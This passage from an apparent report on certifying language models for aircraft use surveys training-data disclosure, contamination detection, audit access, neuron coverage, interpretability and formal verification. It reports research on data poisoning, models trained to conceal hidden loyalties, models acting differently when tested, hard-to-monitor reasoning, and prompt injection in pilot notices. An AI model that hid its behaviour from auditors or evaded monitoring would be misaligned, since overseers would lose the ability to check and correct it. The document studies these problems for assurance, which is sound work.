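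Training data was the weakest area. Companies received 31% of the available points for describing how they acquired their data and 15% for describing its properties, such as its size and mix of languages. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on properties, including AI21 Labs, which scored 92% on acquisition. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta published their models' weights but still scored only 20% on properties, for disclosing the size of the data.

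The table compares what these disclosures contain with what a certifier would want. The last column assumes a company with full marks.

| What a certifier needs | EU summary | California summary | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Main data sets and most-scraped websites | Sources or owners of the data sets | Five largest sources of each kind |
| Coverage of the operating conditions | Broad types of content | Types and approximate number of data points | Mix of languages and subject areas |
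| Separation from test data | Nothing | Nothing | Measured overlap with the tests (no company scored) |
| The exact data, for later checks | No copy or item-by-item list | No copy or item-by-item list | Outside access, and enough detail to replicate the data |

Even full marks on the index would leave large gaps. It covers only the five largest sources of each kind, because companies disclosed nothing when an earlier edition covered all of them. Those five may account for most of the text, but 250 poisoned documents or the only page about a rare failure could come from any of the others.

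The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are closer to what certifiers need. They include detailed requirements for data governance, as the Council of the EU notes, and take effect later than the duties for general-purpose models. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to these rules, so aviation applicants would meet the requirements through EASA's own rules and would have to submit evidence to an authority. A public summary of training data can still be useful at the start of a project, for example to rule out a model whose developer can't name its main sources.

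### What can stand in for the missing records

The most direct substitute is a fully open model. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its training data, its training code and copies of the model from different stages of training. An assessor can search the data for test questions, as the contamination researchers did, or for text from a website that has become suspect. Souly and colleagues ran an experiment with Pythia, an older open model. Its developers had published the code and the complete state of training at many points, so the team could resume training from the halfway point, change the data and observe the effect. An outsider can't get this kind of evidence about causes from a summary.

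Publishing a model's training data shows what the data contain but doesn't make them suitable for an aircraft system. Olmo 3 was trained mostly on the same kind of web text as other language models, and nobody selected that text to cover an aircraft's operating conditions. The advantage of open data for a certifier is that the developers of a cockpit assistant could count the relevant text, find what is missing, add their own documented data and keep the whole collection under configuration control.

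Tools that trace a model's output back to its training text make such data easier to use. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, which searches trillions of tokens in a few seconds and highlights the parts of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. If a model gives a wrong limit for the landing gear, an engineer might find the same sentence on a hobbyist's website. The match proves that the sentence was in the data but not that the model got the error from there, since the same claim may appear elsewhere in other words, and many matches are just common phrases. To establish the cause, someone would have to retrain the model without the page or estimate the result of doing so.

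For models with secret data, researchers have tried to work out from a model's behaviour whether it saw a particular text. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of the questions. If the order in a published test is arbitrary, a model that never saw the test has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. The tester measures the probability that the model gives to the whole test in its published order, and then does the same for m random orders. For a model that never saw the test, the chance that the published order comes first is

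1 / (m + 1)

To check whether a model trained on a published test, a tester can compare the probability the model assigns to the questions in their published order with the probabilities it assigns to them in 99 random orders. If the published order is arbitrary and the model never saw the test, the published order has a 1% chance of scoring highest. If it does score highest, the tester has good evidence that the model trained on the test. The method requires the model's probabilities, which many hosted services do not provide in full. It also misses questions that were paraphrased or appeared in a different order in the training data.

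It is much harder to tell whether a model saw one particular document. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several methods on Pythia models, where they could check the answers. In most settings the methods were barely better than guessing. Models are trained on so much text, usually only once or a few times, that a single document leaves little trace. Some methods had seemed to work in earlier studies because the documents from outside the training data were newer than those in it, so the methods were partly detecting the documents' age. These tests can show that contamination happened, but an applicant needs to show that a test set is clean, and a negative result doesn't do that.

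An applicant can avoid part of the problem by writing new questions after the model's training ends. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this with more than 1,000 school arithmetic problems that closely imitated a popular test. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Contamination can therefore inflate scores without explaining all of a model's ability, and a new test shows how large the effect is for a given model.

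Aviation is beginning to get its own tests. One is Pre-Flight (Brooker and Hughes, 2026), which measures knowledge of aviation operations. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) examines how models handle notices to pilots that contain hidden instructions, and cites Pre-Flight. Two experts independently labelled the scenarios in that study. Such labelling is slow, which limits how many questions a specialised test can have and so how low a failure rate it can establish.

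A new test gives direct evidence of how a model performs in the conditions the test samples, whatever the training data contained. It can't reveal a backdoor, and it doesn't explain why the model should work in conditions that the test leaves out. A test also stops being new once models train on its questions. If someone publishes the questions, the next web crawl may collect them for training. Even an unpublished test can leak if the applicant runs it on a hosted model, because some providers train on what their customers send. To prevent that, the applicant would need a contract that forbids such training, or a copy of the model on its own computers.

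## What open-source, open-weight and hosted models let an assessor examine

An applicant who can't get a developer's records might look for an open-source model instead, since anyone can inspect open-source software. This reasoning works well for ordinary software, because people write and review it as source code. Anyone with the source code and the right compiler can also usually rebuild the program and compare the result with the copy on the aircraft.

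A model's weights are more like a compiled program than source code, because they are produced by a training process that may stay hidden. A developer can publish the weights without the parts that people wrote, such as the training code, the filtering rules and the instructions for annotators. An assessor therefore learns little from the label "open source" unless the developer also says which parts are open.

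### What "open source" means for a model

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit behind the usual definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. A system qualifies if everyone is free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", a full description of the training data that is detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The description must include where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it.

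The definition doesn't always require developers to share training data. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisation divides this data into four classes. Developers must share data that the law lets them pass on. They must say where to find public data and where to obtain data from third parties, including for a fee. They only have to describe data that they can't share, such as patients' records. The organisation argues that open-source AI could hardly exist in medicine without this exception. It also rejects the comparison between training data and source code, because people who modify a trained model don't necessarily use the original data.

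Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, objects that the public can't reproduce a system without its training data. He says that the Open Source Initiative didn't require the release of training data because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. He would have preferred it to publish recommendations for the time being. In slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference, the Free Software Foundation similarly said that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. The Open Source Initiative replies that such a requirement would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

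Both sides are arguing mainly about the freedom to study and change a model. An assessor has to explain the behaviour of one particular model, so a substantially equivalent one is a poor substitute. The equivalent model might answer differently at 499 feet, and a certifier would treat it as a new version. Even the full data may not be enough to recreate the original exactly, because developers struggle to repeat their own training, according to the Open Source Initiative. But an assessor with the data can at least search it for test questions or planted text.

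In May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) countries adopted a non-binding vocabulary with four labels:

| Label | Weights and code to run the model | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open-source licence | Released | Released in full |
| Open Source AI | Open-source licence | Released | Released, with a description of any data that is legally or technically impossible to share |
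| Open Weights AI | Open-source licence | Not required | Not required |
| Weights Available AI | Licence with restrictions, for example on commercial use | Not required | Not required |

The first label corresponds to a fully open model, and the last two describe open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the document, says the second label allows fewer exceptions than its own definition. Meta's Muse Spark Open shows why the labels are useful. EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a forum discussion for a European conference, notes that Meta released the model's weights in October 2026 under a licence with commercial restrictions. Meta calls the model "open-weight", but in the G7's vocabulary it is only "weights available".

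### How open current models are

Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives models up to 18 points and converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100. Six points are for access to the weights and the terms of their licence, and twelve are for openness about training data and methods. In early December 2026, the highest score was 89, shared by several versions of Ai2's Olmo, the Swiss model Apertus and K2 from the Institute of Foundation Models. Their developers share all the training data, and the models lose points only for the terms of the data's licence. The lowest score was 6, or one point out of 18, for models including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

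A single score is a rough guide for an assessor, because at least a third of the points depend on licence terms, which add nothing to inspect. A model with unrestricted weights and no information about its training would score 33.

The European Open Source AI Index, run from Radboud University in the Netherlands, instead rates each model on 14 criteria. One covers the data for the *base model*, which is produced by the first and largest stage of training, and another covers the data for the finished model that people use. Providers often publish the data for the finished model but keep the base model's data secret. The index includes any system whose provider calls it open. The extreme case is Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, which Proton called open source although the index rated nothing about it as open.

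An assessor may have very little information about a hosted model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the website for Wan and colleagues' study, reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in 2025 for information about the model itself, including its size and architecture. An assessor might therefore not know how many weights one of these companies' main models has.

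Participants in an EOLE workshop in June 2026 said that there were still few fully open models and that people did not yet regard them as frontier models. An applicant may have to choose between a more capable model and a better-documented one.

### Which checks each kind of release permits

Activations, which appear in this table, are the intermediate numbers that a model calculates on the way from an input to an output.

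| Check | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated testing | Within the provider's usage limits | As much as the assessor's computers allow | As much as the assessor's computers allow |
| Freezing a version | Only while the provider keeps it running | Yes, by storing the weights and the software that runs them | Yes, with the data and training code as well |
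| Examining activations | Only by special arrangement | Yes | Yes, including at earlier stages of training if the developer released them |
| Retraining | At most, extra training through the provider's service | Extra training, starting from the released weights | From scratch, with enough computing power |
| Auditing the training data | Only by special arrangement | Usually no better than for a hosted model | Yes |

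Downloadable weights help a lot with the first three checks but hardly at all with the last. Usage limits on a hosted model can be enough to rule out a demanding test. If a provider accepted 1,000 requests a minute, collecting the three billion answers needed to test a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per answer would take nearly six years.

A hosted service may also put filters in front of the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that such safeguards can hide what the model can do. If the finished product uses the same filters, an assessor will want to test it with them in place, but also to see how the model behaves without them, since a filter that caught every bad answer in the test might miss the next one.

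### Whether queries are enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to send questions and read answers. They distinguish four main kinds of access:

- *Black-box* access allows queries only.
- *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of tokens.
- *White-box* access opens up the weights and activations, and lets the auditor train the model further.
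- *Outside-the-box* access covers the records around the model, such as its training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

They argue against relying on queries because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter, so auditors tend to miss rare failures and backdoors. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, which is much more efficient than guessing. They can also train the model a little more to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

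*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum for audits but accepts that some may need deeper access. Black-box tests show what the system does in practice, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk of leaks for the developer. Showing what the system does in practice is useful for certification, because a finding about a model's internal calculations still has to be connected to something that could happen in flight.

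More recent experiments give some support to both sides. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) tested language models for bias in four simulated tasks, including credit scoring and college admissions. The usual black-box test changes words that reveal a person's gender or race and checks whether the decision changes. Cyberey and colleagues kept the text neutral and altered the model's internal representation of gender or race instead. They found substantial bias even where the usual test found little or none. A different black-box test then confirmed the bias, so queries could reveal it, but only once somebody knew which queries to try.

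In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found black-box methods more successful. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and was further trained not to reveal it. An AI agent investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

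| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes many varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a white-box method that pushes the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some other white-box tools helped, but only with the models that were easiest to investigate. Their limited benefit may be partly due to the agent, which often failed to use good evidence from a tool. The most successful method required the target to continue plain text without the usual markers of a conversation. Hosted chat services normally add those markers, so an ordinary customer couldn't run this test, although it is classed as black-box. Even the best tools missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of runs.

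In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit small networks that predict deaths among patients with bleeding around the brain. They trained one network on simulated records that left out some deaths among women farmers over 65. With a tool for running calculations, Astra found the affected group in all six attempts, and it did as well when it could only query a network as when it could read the weights. The networks had at most 20 inputs and 38,401 weights, so Astra could vary the inputs systematically, but nobody can cover a language model's possible prompts in the same way.

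A model may also behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this increasingly undermines black-box tests for deception. The evidence doesn't show that white-box tools find more faults in general, but it gives an assessor good reason to want both kinds of test.

For certification, outside-the-box records matter at least as much as white-box access, because learning assurance depends on them and testing the finished model cannot replace them. An open-weight release gives an assessor full white-box access but may include no records. The provider of a hosted model could show an assessor its records while keeping the weights on its own computers.

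### How providers can give an assessor more

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors deeper access while the weights stay with the provider. An auditor could run white-box tests through an interface that returns results but prevents copying, or develop tests on a mock version of the model and data for the provider to run on the real ones. For unrestricted access, the auditor could work in a secure room at the provider's site under a confidentiality agreement. International nuclear inspectors also work on site, and financial auditors handle confidential records under legal duties.

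These methods reduce the risk of leaks without removing it. As Charnock and colleagues point out, even token probabilities can let an outsider work out details of a model's architecture. They consider such risks manageable and propose three levels of access, which combine access to the model with information about it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
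|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The levels are meant to fill a gap in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the Code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't specify what that means in practice. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, also calls for shared tiers of access.

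At present, the developer usually decides what an assessor can examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often get only black-box access, and that access to model internals, source code and training data is highly limited. Some evaluators have had more access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave an outside evaluator of GPT-5 between two and three weeks before release, and that at least one evaluator could use a version that had no safety filters and had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues note that two evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

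These arrangements are for checking dangerous capabilities, mostly around a model's launch. A certification assessor would need the same version to still be available after an incident or a change, perhaps many years later. An applicant would have to secure that by contract.

### Keeping track of the model

Hosted models make configuration control difficult because the provider can change or withdraw them. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Half the numbers were prime, so the June version did about as well as random guessing.

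They also asked the model for programs that would pass an automatic judge without any editing. The share that passed fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, more of the June programs passed than the March ones. A product that fed the model's output straight into another program could therefore have failed after an update that improved the model's code.

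OpenAI had labelled these versions by date, so a customer could choose the older one for as long as OpenAI offered it. That may be far shorter than the decades an aircraft stays in service. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users of Codex, its code-writing model, about three days' notice that it would shut the service down. Roughly a hundred research papers had relied on Codex, and after protests OpenAI kept it available to researchers.

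Open weights solve this problem well. The applicant can store the file, record a checksum and give it a part number, as with any other software loaded onto an aircraft. An independent laboratory can test the same file without the developer's permission, and test it again after an accident. For configuration control, an open-weight model may therefore be a better choice than a much stronger hosted one.

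The developer also loses control of the copies. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) favours open release on balance, but lists as a disadvantage that nobody can roll back an open model or force its users to update. If the developer finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a warning but may not know who needs to read it. The applicant would have to watch for such warnings, just as it watches for faults in other parts from suppliers.

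People also alter copies of open-weight models and publish them under new names. They *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own data, or compress it to run on smaller computers. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a compressed language model called Miqu to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other users noticed that it answered much like a commercial model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an old Mistral model, and that Mistral had trained it starting from Meta's Llama 2.

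Someone who downloaded the leaked model Miqu in its first days could have kept an unchanged copy of the file without knowing that it came from Mistral, or that Meta had done the first part of the training. They also couldn't have measured how compression had changed the model, because the leak didn't include the uncompressed weights.

Most copies have a more reputable origin, but their records may still be incomplete. In its July 2025 list of popular text models, the European Open Source AI Index names one of Meta's Llama models as the base of 16 models from other organisations. Even this list can omit intermediate models. For example, it gives LLaMA as the base of StableVicuna, whose developers started from Vicuna, another group's fine-tuned version of LLaMA. According to the Index, a model is fully open only if the data from every step in such a chain is public. It finds that developers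 often claim full openness for their models while obscuring parts of the chain.

As with other conversions, developers have to verify a model again after compressing it. Hu and Prakash (2024), in *Open Source Machine Learning Model Safety Assurance for Embedded Edge Systems*, a paper from the chip company SiMa.ai, recommend doing this with a measure that suits the application. They also warn that model files can be malicious. The security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, some of which could run an attacker's code on the user's computer.

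An applicant can avoid much of this trouble by downloading the weights from the original developer, doing any fine-tuning and compression itself, and recording each step. Its records will cover only the work done after the download, so any gaps in what the developer published will remain.

### What EU law makes developers tell their customers

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. This duty is separate from the public summary of training data. The documentation has to help the firm understand what the model can and can't do, and the provider must keep it up to date. Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum contents, which include:

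- the tasks the model is for, and the acceptable uses
- its architecture and number of weights
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the software, instructions and other technical means needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the provider curated them

Providers are exempt from this duty if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They must still publish the training-data summary and have a copyright policy. The exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Eiras and colleagues describe the Act's lighter treatment of open-source providers as a way to protect them from risks that arise when others use their models.

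A company building a cockpit assistant could therefore be entitled to more documents from the provider of a hosted model than from the developer of an exempt open-weight model. The company can study the open model's architecture and measure its limits directly, but it can't work out from the weights how the developer chose the training data. The Act also doesn't require the exempt developer to keep a customer's documentation up to date.

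Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that restricts commercial use doesn't qualify for the exemption. A developer that releases "weights available" models may therefore owe its customers documentation that it could avoid by choosing a less restrictive licence. People who publish modified copies often owe little as well. They normally become the modified model's provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Compression or light fine-tuning would rarely come close to that threshold.

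The loss is limited because Annex XII doesn't require the training data itself, detailed test results or a record of the developer's checks. A firm with the complete documentation would still lack most of the evidence that EASA wants for learning assurance. Some open-source developers, such as Ai2, publish far more than the Act would require, but a developer can qualify for the exemption without releasing any training data or training code.

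## Why having a model's weights does not replace reviewing its code

An assessor who downloads an open-weight model has every number the computer needs to run it. With conventional software, having the whole program is enough to begin a review. Traceability and structural coverage then support the claim that every part of the program serves a requirement and that it contains no leftover code, such as a forgotten branch that mutes the altitude warning during maintenance.

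Reviewers can't establish from the weights alone that a model has no unintended behaviour, because its behaviour depends on those numbers and hardly at all on the code that multiplies them. The main challenges EASA lists for learned components include showing the absence of "unintended behaviour" and people's limited ability to understand these components.

### Full coverage of a faulty network

A network small enough to check by hand shows the problem. Suppose ordinary code has already confirmed that the altimeter reading is valid and the wheels are up, and a network with two *neurons* decides whether to warn the pilots. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. With the height h in whole feet:

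first neuron = max(0, 500 − h)

second neuron = max(0, 499 − h)

output = first neuron − w × second neuron

The warning comes on if the output is above 0.5. The network works correctly when the weight w is 1. The table compares it with a version in which w is 1.02.

| Height | Output with w = 1 | Output with w = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 0, no warning | 0, no warning |
| 498 feet | 1, warning | 0.98, warning |
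| 475 feet | 1, warning | 0.52, warning |
| 474 feet | 1, warning | 0.50, no warning |
| 100 feet | 1, warning | −6.98, no warning |

Both versions run the same code. A test at 498 feet executes every line. A second test at 500 feet makes the decision false, which completes the coverage for Level A because the decision has only one condition. The faulty network passes both tests and those at 499 and 501 feet, but gives no warning from 474 feet down to the ground.

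Code coverage doesn't reveal wrong numbers in conventional code, but a reviewer can compare the numbers with the requirements. If a requirement specifies a value of 500, for example, the reviewer can check that the programmer wrote 500. A reviewer can't check a language model's weights this way, because no requirement specifies what any of them should be.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) showed that code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a larger neural network has been tested. In most of the systems tested, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. The paper instead proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage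 as the counterpart of statement coverage.

DeepXplore uses neuron coverage to look for new tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and changes an input step by step to make the networks disagree and to activate neurons that were inactive before. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the picture first. In one test, a self-driving network correctly turned left in the original image but turned right and hit the guard rail in a slightly darker version. The program found thousands of errors in 15 networks, taking less than a second per error on average on a laptop.

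This is a good way to find faults, but high neuron coverage doesn't show that the tests were thorough. In the altitude example, the test at 498 feet activates both neurons, so the faulty network reaches 100% coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and reports unusual behaviour that appeared only in tests beyond full coverage. A tester can also reach 100% sooner by setting the threshold low.

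One of the stricter measures researchers have proposed divides the range of values that each neuron took during training into k sections and requires the tests to reach every section. With ten sections per neuron, this would catch the faulty altitude network, because the tests would have to include low heights. However, the measure treats each neuron separately, and a fault may appear only when several neurons have a particular combination of values. Two neurons with ten sections each have up to 100 combinations of sections, and 300 neurons have up to 10³⁰⁰.

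Another measure, modelled on the Level A rule, checks whether a change in one neuron's sign can by itself change the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates this and five other measures, and applies it to image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway.

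Several experiments cast doubt on whether these measures track robustness or the ability to find defects. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared 100 networks and found that raising coverage did not make them more robust. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated tests with increasing neuron coverage, and the tests with higher coverage found fewer defects and used less natural pictures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that searching for high coverage finds fewer defects than calculating which changes to an input would push the network towards an error.

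*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) did find some situations in which coverage measures were useful, particularly when testers combined neuron-based measures with others that compare the tests with the training data. Coverage can therefore help testers choose varied inputs. But it can't do what structural coverage does in DO-178C, because developers have no requirement to check a neuron against, whether or not it activates.

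### Tracing an answer through the model

*Interpretability* researchers try to explain what the numbers inside a model do. If they succeeded completely, an assessor could read a network roughly as a reviewer reads code. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes one of the most detailed methods so far. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies that method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

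One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had worked out that the state was Texas or had just memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The method has six steps:

1. Train a second network to imitate the layers that contain the model's neurons. This network has 30 million *features*, units that are rarely active and often correspond to something a person can recognise.
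2. Read the texts that activate each important feature most strongly, and give it a label such as "Texas".
3. Run the prompt and fill in whatever the imitation misses with *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret. Copy the *attention* patterns, which determine how information moves between words, from the original model.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.
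5. Remove the least important features and connections. This typically makes the diagram ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained.
6. Go back to the original model, suppress or add the features in question, and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

The diagram contained a path from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to Austin, as well as a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because changing that step produced the answer it should lead to.

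Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. In a smaller test model, the best imitation produced the same next token as the original in half of cases on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. Ameisen and colleagues also found that the imitation predicted the effect of a change fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew over further layers.

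The failures they describe would matter to an assessor:

- When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the diagram showed that it picked the option it had marked as correct. It didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that step depended on attention, which the method copies without explaining.
- When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly everything in that part of the diagram was an error node, so nobody could trace why the model refused.
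- The diagrams leave out inactive features, but a model may invent an answer because something switched off its "can't answer" features.

Labels can also be wrong. For addition, the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on examples of text alone. One feature that seemed to represent sums ending in 5 responded to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Few features of a cockpit assistant would allow such a complete check.

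Each diagram also explains only one token of one answer. A perfect explanation of the warning at 498 feet would not show what the model does at 474 feet.

An assessor who reads only a reasoning model's written steps, which seem to offer an easier explanation of its answer, could miss the step that decided it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 to be much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

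### Neurons that people can read

Circuit tracing needs an imitation of the model because researchers had largely given up on reading neurons directly. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, since many neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

That view changed considerably in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can trace a model's computations using about as few neurons as learned features. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that most neurons in current models are understandable. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in the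 open-weight model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says that the figure depends on what counts as one job. His colleagues gave more precise measurements in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, a second model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of text.

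*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the name "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

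Critics have mainly questioned how far the results generalise. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model's expert layers increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the companies knows whether the findings apply to models with secret designs.

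Even if Cammarata is right, being able to read a neuron falls far short of verifying a requirement. A requirement states what must happen every time, and a neuron's description only summarises when it is usually active. Telling passages that activate a neuron from random ones is also fairly easy. Predicting how the neuron reacts to two nearly identical warnings would be a harder test. The activations that researchers switched off matter little on average, but they could still matter in a rare emergency.

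Labeling a neuron also doesn't connect it to anything the aircraft needs. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic*. If a reviewer found code about the *Titanic* in a cockpit assistant, DO-178C would require the developer to remove or justify it. A general-purpose language model consists largely of material unrelated to the aircraft, and removing it might damage something useful.

Sherifi describes an approach that might suit this situation better. NASA and several aerospace companies have worked on three *overarching properties* for certification: the specified behaviour is what people want, the system does what the specification says, and any part the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable effect. Under the third, called *innocuity*, a developer could keep the *Titanic* neuron by showing that it does no harm. But the developer would have to show how the neuron interacts with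 the rest of the model on every relevant input, which a description of one neuron can't do.

For now, interpretability is more useful for finding faults than for showing that none exist. In a second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that examining neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An applicant who claims to have removed an unwanted function from a model should therefore expect an assessor to look inside the model.

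Two prominent research teams have also moved away from trying to understand models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), and Anthropic's followed in December 2026. Lindsey explains that the Anthropic team now spends more time monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. That work could help accident investigators, who need to explain a particular failure, even if it never produces a complete account of a model.

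### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification doesn't require anyone to understand the neurons. A program called a verifier tries to prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range. For the altitude network, the verifier might try to prove that the output is above 0.5 at every height from 0 to 499 feet.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. For these heights, the first neuron's value lies between 1 and 500, and the second's lies between 0 and 499. With w = 1, the lowest output these ranges allow is 1 − 499 = −498. The proof therefore fails, even though the real output is always 1. The bound is loose because the method treats the two neurons as independent, although the same height determines both.

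Better verifiers keep track of this connection. Neither total falls below zero in this range, so the verifier can write the output as

(500 − h) − (499 − h) = 1

This proves the property for all these heights at once, including fractions of a foot. With w = 1.02, the output is 0.02h − 8.98, which falls to −8.98 at ground level. The verifier reports that height as a counterexample, revealing the fault that full structural coverage missed.

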